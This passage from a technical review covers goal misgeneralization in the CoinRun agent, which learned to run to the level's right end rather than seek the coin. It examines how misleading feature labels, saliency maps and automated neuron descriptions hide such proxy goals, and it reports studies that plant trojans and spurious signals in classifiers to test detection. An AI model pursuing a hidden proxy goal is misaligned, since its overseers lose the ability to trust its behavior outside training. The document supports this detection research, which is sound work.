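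The last row provides a comparison that many such tests lack. When the buzzsaws really were invisible, 32.20% of levels ended in a collision with one, so the edit produced only about two-fifths of the failures that complete blindness to them would. Repeating the procedure raised this share to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network therefore has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and finding one feature for an object doesn't show that it is the only one.

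Both edits concerned hazards. The team reported no edit that removed the coin feature, which would have been more informative about the agent's goal. If the agent had still finished nearly every level without that feature, that would have suggested that it didn't need to see the coin, but not proved it, because the network could have had a second coin detector.

### Why credit for coins says little about the goal

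Hilton's team warned that attributions for this network could be odd. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it. The team's best guess was collinearity, which means two things vary together so closely that training can't determine how much weight to give each. One possible cause it mentioned was that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level.

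Its toy example is easy to write out. Suppose the critic's estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. Let $C$ be 1 when a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and let $W$ be the same for the end wall:

$$V = V_0 + aC + bW$$

In the training levels, $C$ and $W$ switch on together, so training fixes only the sum $a + b = 2$. The network would predict about equally well with 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, or 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall. A large attribution to coins therefore depends partly on how this particular network happened to split the 2 points.

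A second problem follows from the attribution formula, and it is worse for someone trying to read off a goal. Suppose that the critic responds only to the combination of a coin and a wall:

$$V = V_0 + 2CW$$

If $C$ and $W$ are treated as the activations and rise together from 0 to 1, the sensitivity to $C$ at the point $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1. The same holds for $W$. The formula therefore gives 1 point to the coin and 1 to the wall, as it would for a critic that simply adds the two. Attributions on the training levels therefore can't distinguish these critics. When the coin is on open ground, the adding critic's estimate still rises by 1 point, while the other critic's estimate doesn't change.

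Nobody has shown that the real critic multiplies in this way, but one incident is consistent with it. Hilton's team looked for moments when the estimate jumped for no good reason, and found one where it rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape happened to be next to a wall, where coins normally are, so this one frame can't show whether the critic would have reacted to the same shape on open ground.

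### The same agent with the coin moved

jbkjr and Langosco first saw the failure in an agent they had trained themselves, and then ran the published one to make sure that it behaved the same way. It did. They also applied the team's own tools to levels with moved coins. In the public examples the coin had received positive attribution, but in the new levels it generally received none.

When they repeated the factorization on frames from these levels, they no longer found a single coin feature. Several directions now had coins among their strongest examples, mixed with buzzsaws in some and with colored ground in others. They called the result somewhat inconclusive, saying that the network is sensitive to coins in some way but that how it detects them seems to depend on the surroundings. A plot of the critic's estimate over one whole attempt was clearer. The estimate may have reacted a little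 to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

In the comments under jbkjr and Langosco's post, Hilton fully agreed with the main conclusion that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. But Hilton raised good objections about what had happened to the coin feature.

The published agent was trained on the original CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from a later version without the speed squares, so the images were unfamiliar in two ways. This may matter for the coin feature in particular, because it also responded to one of the squares. Some of the break-up could be due to the missing squares rather than the moved coin. Hilton pointed out that trained networks were available for both versions, so someone could separate the two effects.

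Hilton next pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the levels with moved coins both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. The network could still have a coin direction with some attribution, but too little to be among the few directions that the factorization keeps. One can test this by choosing the directions on ordinary levels, holding them fixed, and computing their attributions on the levels with moved coins.

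If the coin's attribution has really fallen, there are again two possible reasons. For a direction that is close to a single channel, the attribution at one position is roughly a product:

$$\text{attr} = a \cdot s$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $s$ is the average sensitivity of the critic's estimate to it. Either the early layers respond less to a coin in an unusual place, which lowers $a$, or the later layers give that response less weight, which lowers $s$. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. The difference matters to an inspector because a low $a$ means that the label "Coin" was too broad and should have been something like "coin in its usual place". If $s$ is low, the label would be right, and the mistake would be assuming that coins affect the critic's estimate wherever they appear.

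The last objection applies to labels generally. A feature's strongest examples show only extreme cases, so a feature that gives coins a small weight can still have coins in most of its examples. Hilton thought the mixed features might be like this and pointed to a similar feature on the team's own list, "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All of its examples contained buzzsaws, but in ordinary play it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

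### Two proxies in one agent

The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues avoids the problem with the two versions because its agents learned on the later version and were tested with moved coins on that version too. It also examines separately what the critic and the actor learned to rely on. In a test with 950 samples, the critic's estimate did not depend on the coin.

The paper's saliency maps alone would not have established this. The maps had large values at the end wall and occasionally at the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws. Like Hilton's team, the researchers found the signs hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to be good for the agent, so they looked only at the magnitudes. They concluded from the maps that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but the coin might still matter somewhat.

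The result from the 950 samples is somewhat at odds with the finding that the yellow-brown shape raised the published critic's estimate by 3 points. The two results come from different networks, trained on different versions of the game. Training doesn't determine how a network divides credit between coin and wall, so two networks could easily divide it differently and still play equally well.

The actor had a different proxy, since it ran through the passable end wall that the critic rated so highly. A plausible reason is that the critic has to predict how close the reward is, whereas the actor only has to choose the next move. A tall wall coming into view is an excellent sign that the reward is near. The next move in CoinRun is nearly always some way of going right, so the actor need not represent the end of the level at all. jbkjr and Langosco similarly suggested in 2021 that training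 favors "move as far right as possible" because it is such a simple rule for choosing actions.

Hilton's team could compute attributions for both the actor and the critic, but it used the critic's to choose which directions to display. That method will find objects that predict success, such as coins and hazards. It could easily miss a rule like "keep going right", which corresponds to no object in the image. The closest published findings to such a rule are a feature labeled "Agent or enemy moving right" and the coin feature's response to the white speed square.

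The agent's behavior may depend slightly on the coin, but it depends far more on getting to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent only on levels with the coin at the end, yet it still missed somewhat fewer coins than an agent that couldn't see them would have.

### Retraining with the coin in other places

The paper then trained agents that differed in how often the coin's position was random. With random positions in just 2% of the levels, agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run on to the end, and more randomization helped further. A reader, adamShimi, commenting on the 2021 version of the results, put the drop at a factor of three. In the paper's standard training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000. Each run took roughly 30 hours on a graphics processor, so the correction takes little compute once someone knows to randomize the coin's position.

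adamShimi also noticed a cost, in that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins grew. The suggested explanation was that a few random coins are enough to teach an agent that running right is too simple, without teaching it to do the harder thing well. A designer who looked only at total reward could mistake this for a sign that the randomization had been a bad idea.

A separate project, *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied how far the coin could move instead of how often. Its agent trained with the coin at random positions within the last 20% of the level, and then went for coins placed anywhere. The project presents this result in videos, some selected for effect and others at random, so there is no failure rate to compare with the other experiments.

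The same approach worked much less well in the maze. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the cheese's region in stages from size 1 to size 16, the mouse kept using location as a proxy long after the corner had stopped being a reliable guide to the cheese.

The layouts of the two games probably explain much of the difference, though no one has tested this. An agent can combine the old habit with the intended goal by going to the usual area and looking for the target once it is near. This always works in CoinRun, because running right takes the agent past every part of the level and it can pick up the coin when it sees it. In a maze, the way to the upper right corner doesn't pass through the lower left, so a mouse that goes to the corner region first and then looks for cheese does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. Randomizing a factor over a modest range may therefore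 be enough in one environment, while the same kind of factor needs a much wider range in another.

### What the labels would have suggested

An inspector who had the labels and attributions from 2020, but no test with moved coins, would naturally conclude that the agent detects coins, treats them as good, and avoids buzzsaws and enemies. That would mean the agent had learned the intended goal and there was no environment factor to randomize.

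A more suspicious inspector might randomize whatever the labels mention, starting with the software's existing settings. According to the documentation of the *Procgen Benchmark*, the suite that contains the later CoinRun, a user can replace the artwork with plain rectangles or randomly generated images, restrict the game to one visual theme, remove the backgrounds and change the difficulty. Reversing the level or moving the coin requires editing the source code, although the code for one game is often shorter than 300 lines. Nearly all the easy options change appearance, and labels that name objects also lead an inspector to randomize appearance.

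The table compares four changes that the labels could plausibly have prompted, and assumes each level stays solvable. Of the four, Langosco and colleagues tried only the change in the coin's position. The other rows follow from the rules of the game.

| Change in the training levels | Label that might prompt it | Does always moving right still earn full reward? | Does heading for the far end still earn full reward? |
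| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin color | "Coin" | Yes | Yes |
| Appearance of the end wall | "Long left-facing wall" | Yes | Yes |
| Direction of the level (half of them mirrored) | "Agent or enemy moving right" | No | Yes |
| Coin position | "Coin", if the inspector doubts where it applies | No | No |

Changing the coin's color creates no reward gap, so at best the inspector would have seen a better coin detector in an agent that still ignored coins.

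Varying the wall's appearance has a subtler defect. If the wall became hard to recognize, the critic might learn to rely more on the coin to predict reward. Attributions to the coin could then rise, which would look like success even though the actor was still going right and collecting every coin. OpenAI had tried a rough form of visual randomization in the first CoinRun experiments, covering parts of each image with randomly colored rectangles. This improved scores on new levels, but those levels also had the coin at the end, so the higher scores could not show which goal the agent had.

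Mirroring half the levels comes closer. An agent that always moves right would fail in every mirrored level, so training would soon eliminate that habit. But the coin would still be at the far end, so the agent could learn to run away from its starting point, using its current velocity to tell which way to continue, without needing to look for a coin. An agent that learned this new proxy would pass every test that used ordinary or mirrored levels.

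Of the four changes, only moving the coin makes both proxies lose reward. OpenAI's 2018 paper already included a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, that scatters several coins at random over the platforms of each level. The agent earns 1 for each coin and another 9 for collecting them all, which sometimes requires retracing its steps.

An inspector could have identified the coin's position as the factor to randomize from the remark about collinearity. The remark is about two things that always appear together at the end of a level, and separating them means moving one. It describes how the game generates its levels, so a person could have made it after watching a few dozen levels, without examining the network.

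## How people misname features

In CoinRun, "Coin" was a reasonable label for reading ordinary frames, but it would have led an inspector to the wrong setting. Labels can be wrong in several ways, which lead to different wrong settings.

### Four kinds of error

Let $F$ be the set of all possible frames on which a feature is strong, $L$ the set of frames that fit its label, and $T$ the frames from the pilot's own training levels. The person who labels the feature normally looks only at frames in $T$, so even a careful label guarantees no more than

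$$F \cap T = L \cap T$$

Outside $T$ the two sets can differ. A label is too broad if the feature responds to only some of what the label covers ($F \subsetneq L$), and too narrow if the feature also responds to other things ($L \subsetneq F$). It names a correlate if it describes a different property that happens to accompany the real one in training. The fourth error can occur even when $F = L$. The label then describes exactly what activates the feature, but the agent's actions don't depend on the feature.

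The examples in this table are illustrative, and all but the last follow agents or proxies described earlier.

| Error | What the feature responds to | Label | What the inspector randomizes | What should have varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too broad | A coin beside a wall | "Coin" | The coin's color | The coin's surroundings |
| Too narrow | Anything yellow | "Yellow diagonal line" | The line's angle | The line's color |
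| Names a correlate | The upper right corner | "Cheese" | The cheese's appearance | The cheese's position |
| Right about activation, wrong about use | A cave background | "Cave background" | The backgrounds | A factor behind some other feature, which the actor does use |

In the first three rows, pursuing the proxy still earns full reward after the change, so the reward gap is zero and the retrained agent can keep its old goal. In the last row, the feature never contained a proxy. The inspector has used a training run to randomize backgrounds and may wrongly conclude that the agent is now safe.

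A label can be both too narrow and too broad. "Coin" was too narrow because the feature also responded to the white speed square, and it was also too broad if the feature missed coins in unusual places. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing its activation affects behavior connected with both. A label that names only one of those concepts is too narrow.

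They also set a standard that rules out the fourth error. If a feature stands for a concept, raising or suppressing it should change the behavior associated with that concept. Many labels would fail this test. One network trained on the Atari game Beam Rider learned to pick out the game's light beams, which are decorative, and ignored the much smaller enemies. "Light beam" would be a correct label there, but it wouldn't help in choosing what to randomize.

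### Why the strongest examples mislead

People usually label a feature from the handful of inputs on which it is strongest. Suppose a feature's strength is

$$f = 3W + C$$

where $W$ is 1 if a tall wall is in view, $C$ is 1 if a coin is in view, and both are otherwise 0. A frame with both scores 4, a wall alone scores 3, and a coin alone scores 1. Every ordinary CoinRun level ends with a coin beside a wall, so there are plenty of frames that score 4. All the top examples will contain a coin, and "coin" will look like a perfect label, although the wall supplies three-quarters of the response.

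The top examples show how often a coin is present when the feature is strong, $P(C \mid f \text{ high})$. An inspector who wants to move the coin needs to know how often the feature is strong when a coin is present, $P(f \text{ high} \mid C)$. Frames that score 3, with a wall and no coin, would show that the label is wrong, but they never appear in the top ten.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the apparent meaning of a feature can also depend on which inputs someone searches. BERT is a language model from Google that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In the same network, the sentences from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event, and those from a collection of novels described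 characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To see how common this was, the researchers annotated groups of ten sentences without knowing whether a group came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw of sentences. Two people looked at each group. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random draws. So random directions, which nobody had reason to think the network used, looked as meaningful as neurons. Across four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

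Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences farthest out in a given direction differ between collections. Second, neighboring sentences in that space resemble each other, so the farthest-out sentences tend to share a theme whether or not the direction encodes it. Third, people are good at finding themes. The six annotators reported from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

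Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. Most of the trends in one collection did not hold in all the others.

The researchers recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets. For a pilot agent, the training levels are one dataset and levels with the coin moved are another. When jbkjr and Langosco switched from the first to the second, the single coin feature in the published CoinRun agent split into several mixed features.

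### Untested claims about game-playing agents

Anyone who reads a saliency map has to decide what concept the bright regions represent. In a pool of 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims, made in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about a reinforcement learning agent's behavior. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the behavior. Only 3 came with further experimental support.

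Those three show that a check can take little effort. In one, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its routes put an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent passed it by. In another, they turned a triangular formation of Space Invaders ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before. In the third, an agent for the submarine game Seaquest seemed not to understand its oxygen meter. Several more runs showed that it mostly died of suffocation rather than in collisions.

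Some of the other claims were almost impossible to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against this.

Atrey and colleagues propose a template to prevent such claims:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R,\ \text{which produces } B$$

$X$ is a set of things in the image, $R$ is what the network supposedly computes from them, and $B$ is a behavior over many frames. For CoinRun, an inspector might write that the coin is salient, so the agent has learned to detect coins wherever they lie, which makes it run toward the coin. This claim is wrong about $R$ if the label is too broad, too narrow or names a correlate, and wrong about $B$ if the network computes $R$ but doesn't act on it.

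Testing such a claim means changing something, and they distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters pixels without altering the state of the game. Blurring a patch of the image is an example.
- A semantics-preserving intervention alters the game state but keeps the concept under test. The mirror image of a wall with a tunnel through it still contains a tunnel.
- A fat-hand intervention also alters concepts that matter to the claim. Teleporting the agent changes its position, but also its distance from every enemy.

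The same change can belong to different classes, depending on the claim. Mirroring the wall preserves "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the right", so an inspector has to write down the concept before choosing the change. A fat-hand change can also make randomization look more informative than it is. If the designer varies the starting position and the retrained agent improves, the improvement might come from something else that changed with the position.

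#### Three experiments

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on two games and tested three claims, using three types of saliency map on each.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at tunnels, and the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways. If the network recognized tunnels regardless of position, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness depended heavily on location, so the label "tunnel" was too broad. Someone who trusted it might have randomized the tunnel's width instead of its horizontal position,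 which was the factor to vary.

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorized route. The researchers reset the displayed score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because the agent died early. But the score's saliency hardly changed, and for the object-based maps its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

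The map had therefore pointed to something that affects the agent's play, but it didn't show how. The agent may use the score to track its place in the game, or an unfamiliar number in the corner may simply disrupt the network. Randomizing the displayed score would be sensible either way, because it doesn't affect the best move and relying on it reduces reward.

The last claim was that enemies become salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby ones. The researchers recorded distance and saliency for five enemies over 1,000 frames and found no consistent relation. For one enemy the correlation was −0.275, which someone could have taken as confirmation. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer and farther themselves, that correlation was −0.028, and none of the five exceeded 0.07 in either direction. An inspector who trusted the label "nearby enemy" would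 have randomized where enemies start because of a pattern that a person had read into the map.

### Finding a shortcut that someone planted

In all these cases the right label is unknown. Experimenters can get around this by planting a shortcut in a network and asking people to find it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did so with image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a background blur) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to other images and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They classed a network as relying on the signal if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10%.

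In the user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and some participants knew that there might be a planted signal. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted signal.

| Explanation shown | Participants not warned | Participants warned |
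| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw the explanations hesitated but did not reject the faulty classifier. With a warning, only concept activation led them to reject it. To use this method, the user collects examples of a suspected concept, finds the matching direction in the network's activations, and measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. As with a probe, the user has to name the concept first. Methods that find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments did little better, since they isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images tested and failed on stripes and blur.

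The attribution maps also produced false alarms. On dog pictures with the tag added, the simplest gradient maps matched the tag's location with a similarity of 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that did not. This is a measured case of the fourth naming error, since the maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may work even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. It scores the methods rather than the people using them, which may explain part of the difference, because people can overlook a clue that an explanation contains.

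Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that links a trigger to a wrong answer. Four of the triggers were small pasted patches, four were visual styles such as jaguar skin, and four were ordinary objects. For example, the network tended to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. The researchers used nine tools that generate or search for images that cause the wrong answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options.

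People using the best tool were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and no tool helped people find the styles. Another 100 people, who saw the images from all nine tools together, did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. The team also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking where the patch was.

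Casper and colleagues found that visualizing the ten inner neurons that most strongly raised the wrong answer was less helpful than visualizing the output neuron for that answer. They suggest that a pattern across many neurons usually represents a trigger, and that studying single neurons turns up many irrelevant features. Someone who inspects a layer of a pilot feature by feature will also run into irrelevant features, but without a list of eight options to choose from. Trojans are also probably easier to find than naturally learned proxies, because networks learn planted associations especially strongly.

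A follow-up contest had better results. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry set a new record on the 12 trojans. Entrants could also try to identify four secret triggers by any means, and two of the five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Styles were still hard to identify.

Both of the fully successful entries compared the tampered network with a clean one. The first looked at which classes the tampered network had begun to confuse. The second turned a long list of words into directions in the network's activations and kept those to which only the tampered network was sensitive. It also let the user test new words immediately. Everything normally associated with a class also activates it. This is a common source of misnaming, and comparing the two networks removes it. For example,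 one of the less successful entries gave "boxing gloves" as the trigger that made the network answer "punching bag", when the trigger was a potted plant.

The natural comparison for a pilot agent is an agent trained on levels where following the proxy isn't rewarded. But people can build those levels only if they already suspect the right factor.

### Working out what an agent is after

These experiments used classifiers, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied an agent. The 124 non-expert participants watched it play a simple strategy game and described how the agent worked. Saliency maps together with bars showing the types of reward the agent expected improved their descriptions significantly over no explanation, but neither aid did so alone.

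In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) studied a task closer to the inspector's. They trained three Pac-Man agents on different rewards, so that one hunted vulnerable ghosts, one went for power pills and one tried only to stay alive. Participants had to work out each agent's strategy. They did best with images that changed a frame as little as possible while making the agent choose another action. For example, if an agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, it may be avoiding a ghost on that path or may not have recognized the path. If the agent takes the path in an altered image without the ghost, that supports the first explanation.

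Unlike top examples, the altered images show what would have to be different for the agent to act differently. However, a separate network generates them, so they may show situations that the game could never produce. An inspector would still have to repeat the change in the game.

### How specific expert labels are

Recent work on human labels mostly concerns language models. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 labels that experts had written for sparse-autoencoder features in two small language models. Although the experts had seen full activation data, they used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features in 18 layers.

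McCann expresses the loss in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits, and an average label supplies 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among $2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$ equally likely features.

A shared label can be accurate, since features in several layers may all respond to plural nouns. But the experts' notes suggest that many labels were too broad. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had a note containing a qualifier such as "mostly" or "except", and some of the "plural nouns" features were active mainly in algebra or scientific text. An inspector who drops such a note loses context that might have pointed to an environment factor.

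Other studies measure whether people agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), two trained annotators sorted 500 features into five broad categories and disagreed on 14%. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether interpretations of 40 features were plausible and agreed on 92.5%. High agreement on plausibility is weak evidence of accuracy, because people can agree when they all see the same confounded evidence. Any number of people could look at ordinary CoinRun frames and agree on "coin" for this reason.

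Numerical measures don't establish whether a feature's name is right either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared standard measures of how interpretable a vision model's sparse-autoencoder features are. The measures didn't correlate with one another or with a score for how well a feature's description predicts its activations.

### Labels as hypotheses

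A good reply to all this is that a label only has to be good enough to suggest a test. Atrey and colleagues take this view of saliency maps, which they recommend for exploration but not for explanation. Moving an object in the pilot's levels requires no retraining, so a wrong guess wastes little work. A rough guess may be enough, since putting the coin on open ground exposes several proxies at once. On this view, even the 49% hit rate from the trojan surveys would be useful.

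The reply is right as long as the inspector tests reassuring labels as well as suspicious ones. "Coin" is a reassuring label, and it becomes a useful hypothesis only if the inspector then asks whether the agent heads for coins everywhere. Most of the claims in the survey were never followed up in this way.

Different naming errors also need different tests. Varying the surroundings of a coin can show that "coin" is too broad. To show that "yellow diagonal line" is too narrow, the inspector has to include yellow things that aren't lines, because more yellow diagonal lines can't reveal the error. Only changing the feature itself can show that the actor ignores it, since tests of what activates a feature don't show whether the actor uses it.

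Correlates are the hardest to catch this way, because the inspector has to think of the other property before separating the two. The participants whom Adebayo and colleagues did not warn had this problem. They could treat every explanation as a hypothesis, but nothing they saw led them to the right one.

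## Feature descriptions written by language models

A person can label a few dozen features by hand, as Hilton's team did for the CoinRun agent, but a large sparse autoencoder has more than 100,000, so researchers have language models write and score most of the descriptions. The models usually work from the same evidence that misleads people, a set of inputs that strongly activated the feature.

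### Describe, predict, score

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method in 2023. They used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. For each neuron, the method has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the network and record how strongly the neuron responds to each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Show GPT-4 some passages on which the neuron responded strongly, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
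3. Give GPT-4 the description without the recorded strengths, and have it predict the neuron's response to each token in a set of passages.
4. Compare the predicted strengths $\hat a$ with the real strengths $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a, a)}{\sigma_{\hat a}\,\sigma_a}$$

The score is an ordinary correlation, so 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it.

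The third step, called simulation, is expensive because the model has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with simpler questions. In detection, the scoring model reads a description and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. A description that names the right words but misses their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both. Writing descriptions for a million features this way costs about $200.

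Scoring that takes less compute also makes it practical to test passages on which the feature is off. A sparse-autoencoder feature is typically active in fewer than one in 10,000 of the relevant passages, so a good description has to exclude almost all of them. The older scores used only a few passages, half of them chosen because the neuron was most active on them.

The earlier feature with strength $f = 3W + C$, where $W$ stands for a tall wall in view and $C$ for a coin, shows what difference the sample makes. Suppose 1,000 random frames from the pilot's levels include 10 with a coin beside a tall wall, 40 with a tall wall alone, and 950 with neither. A language model generates the description "coin" from the strongest frames. The scoring model then predicts a high strength for frames with a coin and zero for the rest.

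If the test consists of the five strongest frames and five random ones, "coin" gets a perfect score unless a random frame shows a wall alone, so its chance of a perfect score is $0.96^5 \approx 0.82$. On all 1,000 frames, the correlation falls to 0.55, and the label accounts for only 10 of the 50 frames on which the feature is active.

| Frames used for scoring | Score of "coin" | Score of "tall wall" |
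| --- | --- | --- |
| Five strongest, plus five random frames that show neither object | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 random frames from the pilot's levels | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Changed levels, where half the frames show a coin and half a tall wall, independently | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The random sample shows which label is better here only because it includes 40 frames with a wall and no coin. If every tall wall in the pilot's levels had a coin beside it, the two labels would make the same predictions on every frame. A larger sample wouldn't help, so someone would have to change the levels to tell which label is better.

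### What an audit of high-scoring descriptions found

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from text, in which a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that five random passages include one is about 0.5%, so the description nearly always gets a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

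They then audited 300 of GPT-4's descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each neuron, they collected sentences that fit the description and sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to 64% of the sentences that fit (the precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the sentences that activated the neurons (the recall). Low precision means that a description is too broad, and low recall means that it is too narrow, so these descriptions tended to be both. A neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

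Within this group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of precision and recall. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate, so the result is weaker evidence against the score than it would be over a wider range. Still, an inspector who sorts features by score and trusts the highest-scoring ones would be relying on these descriptions.

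Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the neurons in the way their descriptions suggest. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the value it had for another year should change the answer to match that other year. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. One possible reason is that the network spreads a concept over many neurons, and they question whether single neurons are the right thing to describe.

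Sparse autoencoders were meant to help with that, but the choice of examples still matters. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the examples that activate a feature most strongly tend to be specific and miss the weaker ones, while examples from the whole range of activation strengths can lead to descriptions too broad to mean much. Either fault would hinder an inspector. A description like "objects in the level" may be correct for every frame without suggesting any parameter to randomize.

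Some features never become active in the sampled text, so a language model has no examples from which to describe them. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% never became active in 10 million tokens of general text. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share was 1%. Likewise, a pilot agent could have a feature that would respond to coins on open ground, but recordings of ordinary play would contain no examples of it being active.

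A program could also make its own examples. Paulo and colleagues mention agents that run repeated experiments to find the best description of a neuron in a vision model. MAIA (2024) is one such agent. An agent like this can try a coin without a wall if it generates that test. For a game-playing pilot, it would also need a way to edit the levels.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

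All the descriptions so far concern the input side, meaning what switches a feature on. A description of the output side covers what the feature does to the network's output once it is on. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that each sparse-autoencoder feature has a separate vector for each job. The encoder's vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder's vector, $u_i$, is what the feature adds to the layer's activations. Ablating the feature, or setting it to zero, removes its contribution:

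$$x' = x - a_i(x)\,u_i$$

In a language model, one can estimate a feature's input-side and output-side meanings without any examples, by comparing the encoder's vector with the model's vectors for input words and the decoder's vector with those for output words. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in early layers had a clear input-side meaning, but almost none had a clear output-side meaning. By the final layer, more than half had a clear output-side meaning. Liu and Deng ablated some of the features whose output words formed a coherent group. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the predicted word's score more than ablating a similar feature without such a group.

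The two sides can differ a lot within one feature. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in the language model Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. To score output-side descriptions, they generate text with the feature changed and text without the change, and measure how much easier it is to guess the description $d$ from the changed text:

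$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(d \mid \text{changed text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(d \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

A feature's effect on the output can vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same features of a small Gemma model in many contexts and found that few pushed the output in a consistent direction. Features associated with copying a word from earlier in the prompt had especially varied effects, which makes sense because the word to copy differs between contexts. A maze agent could have a similar feature for "the way to the target", which would favor moving left in one level and up in another.

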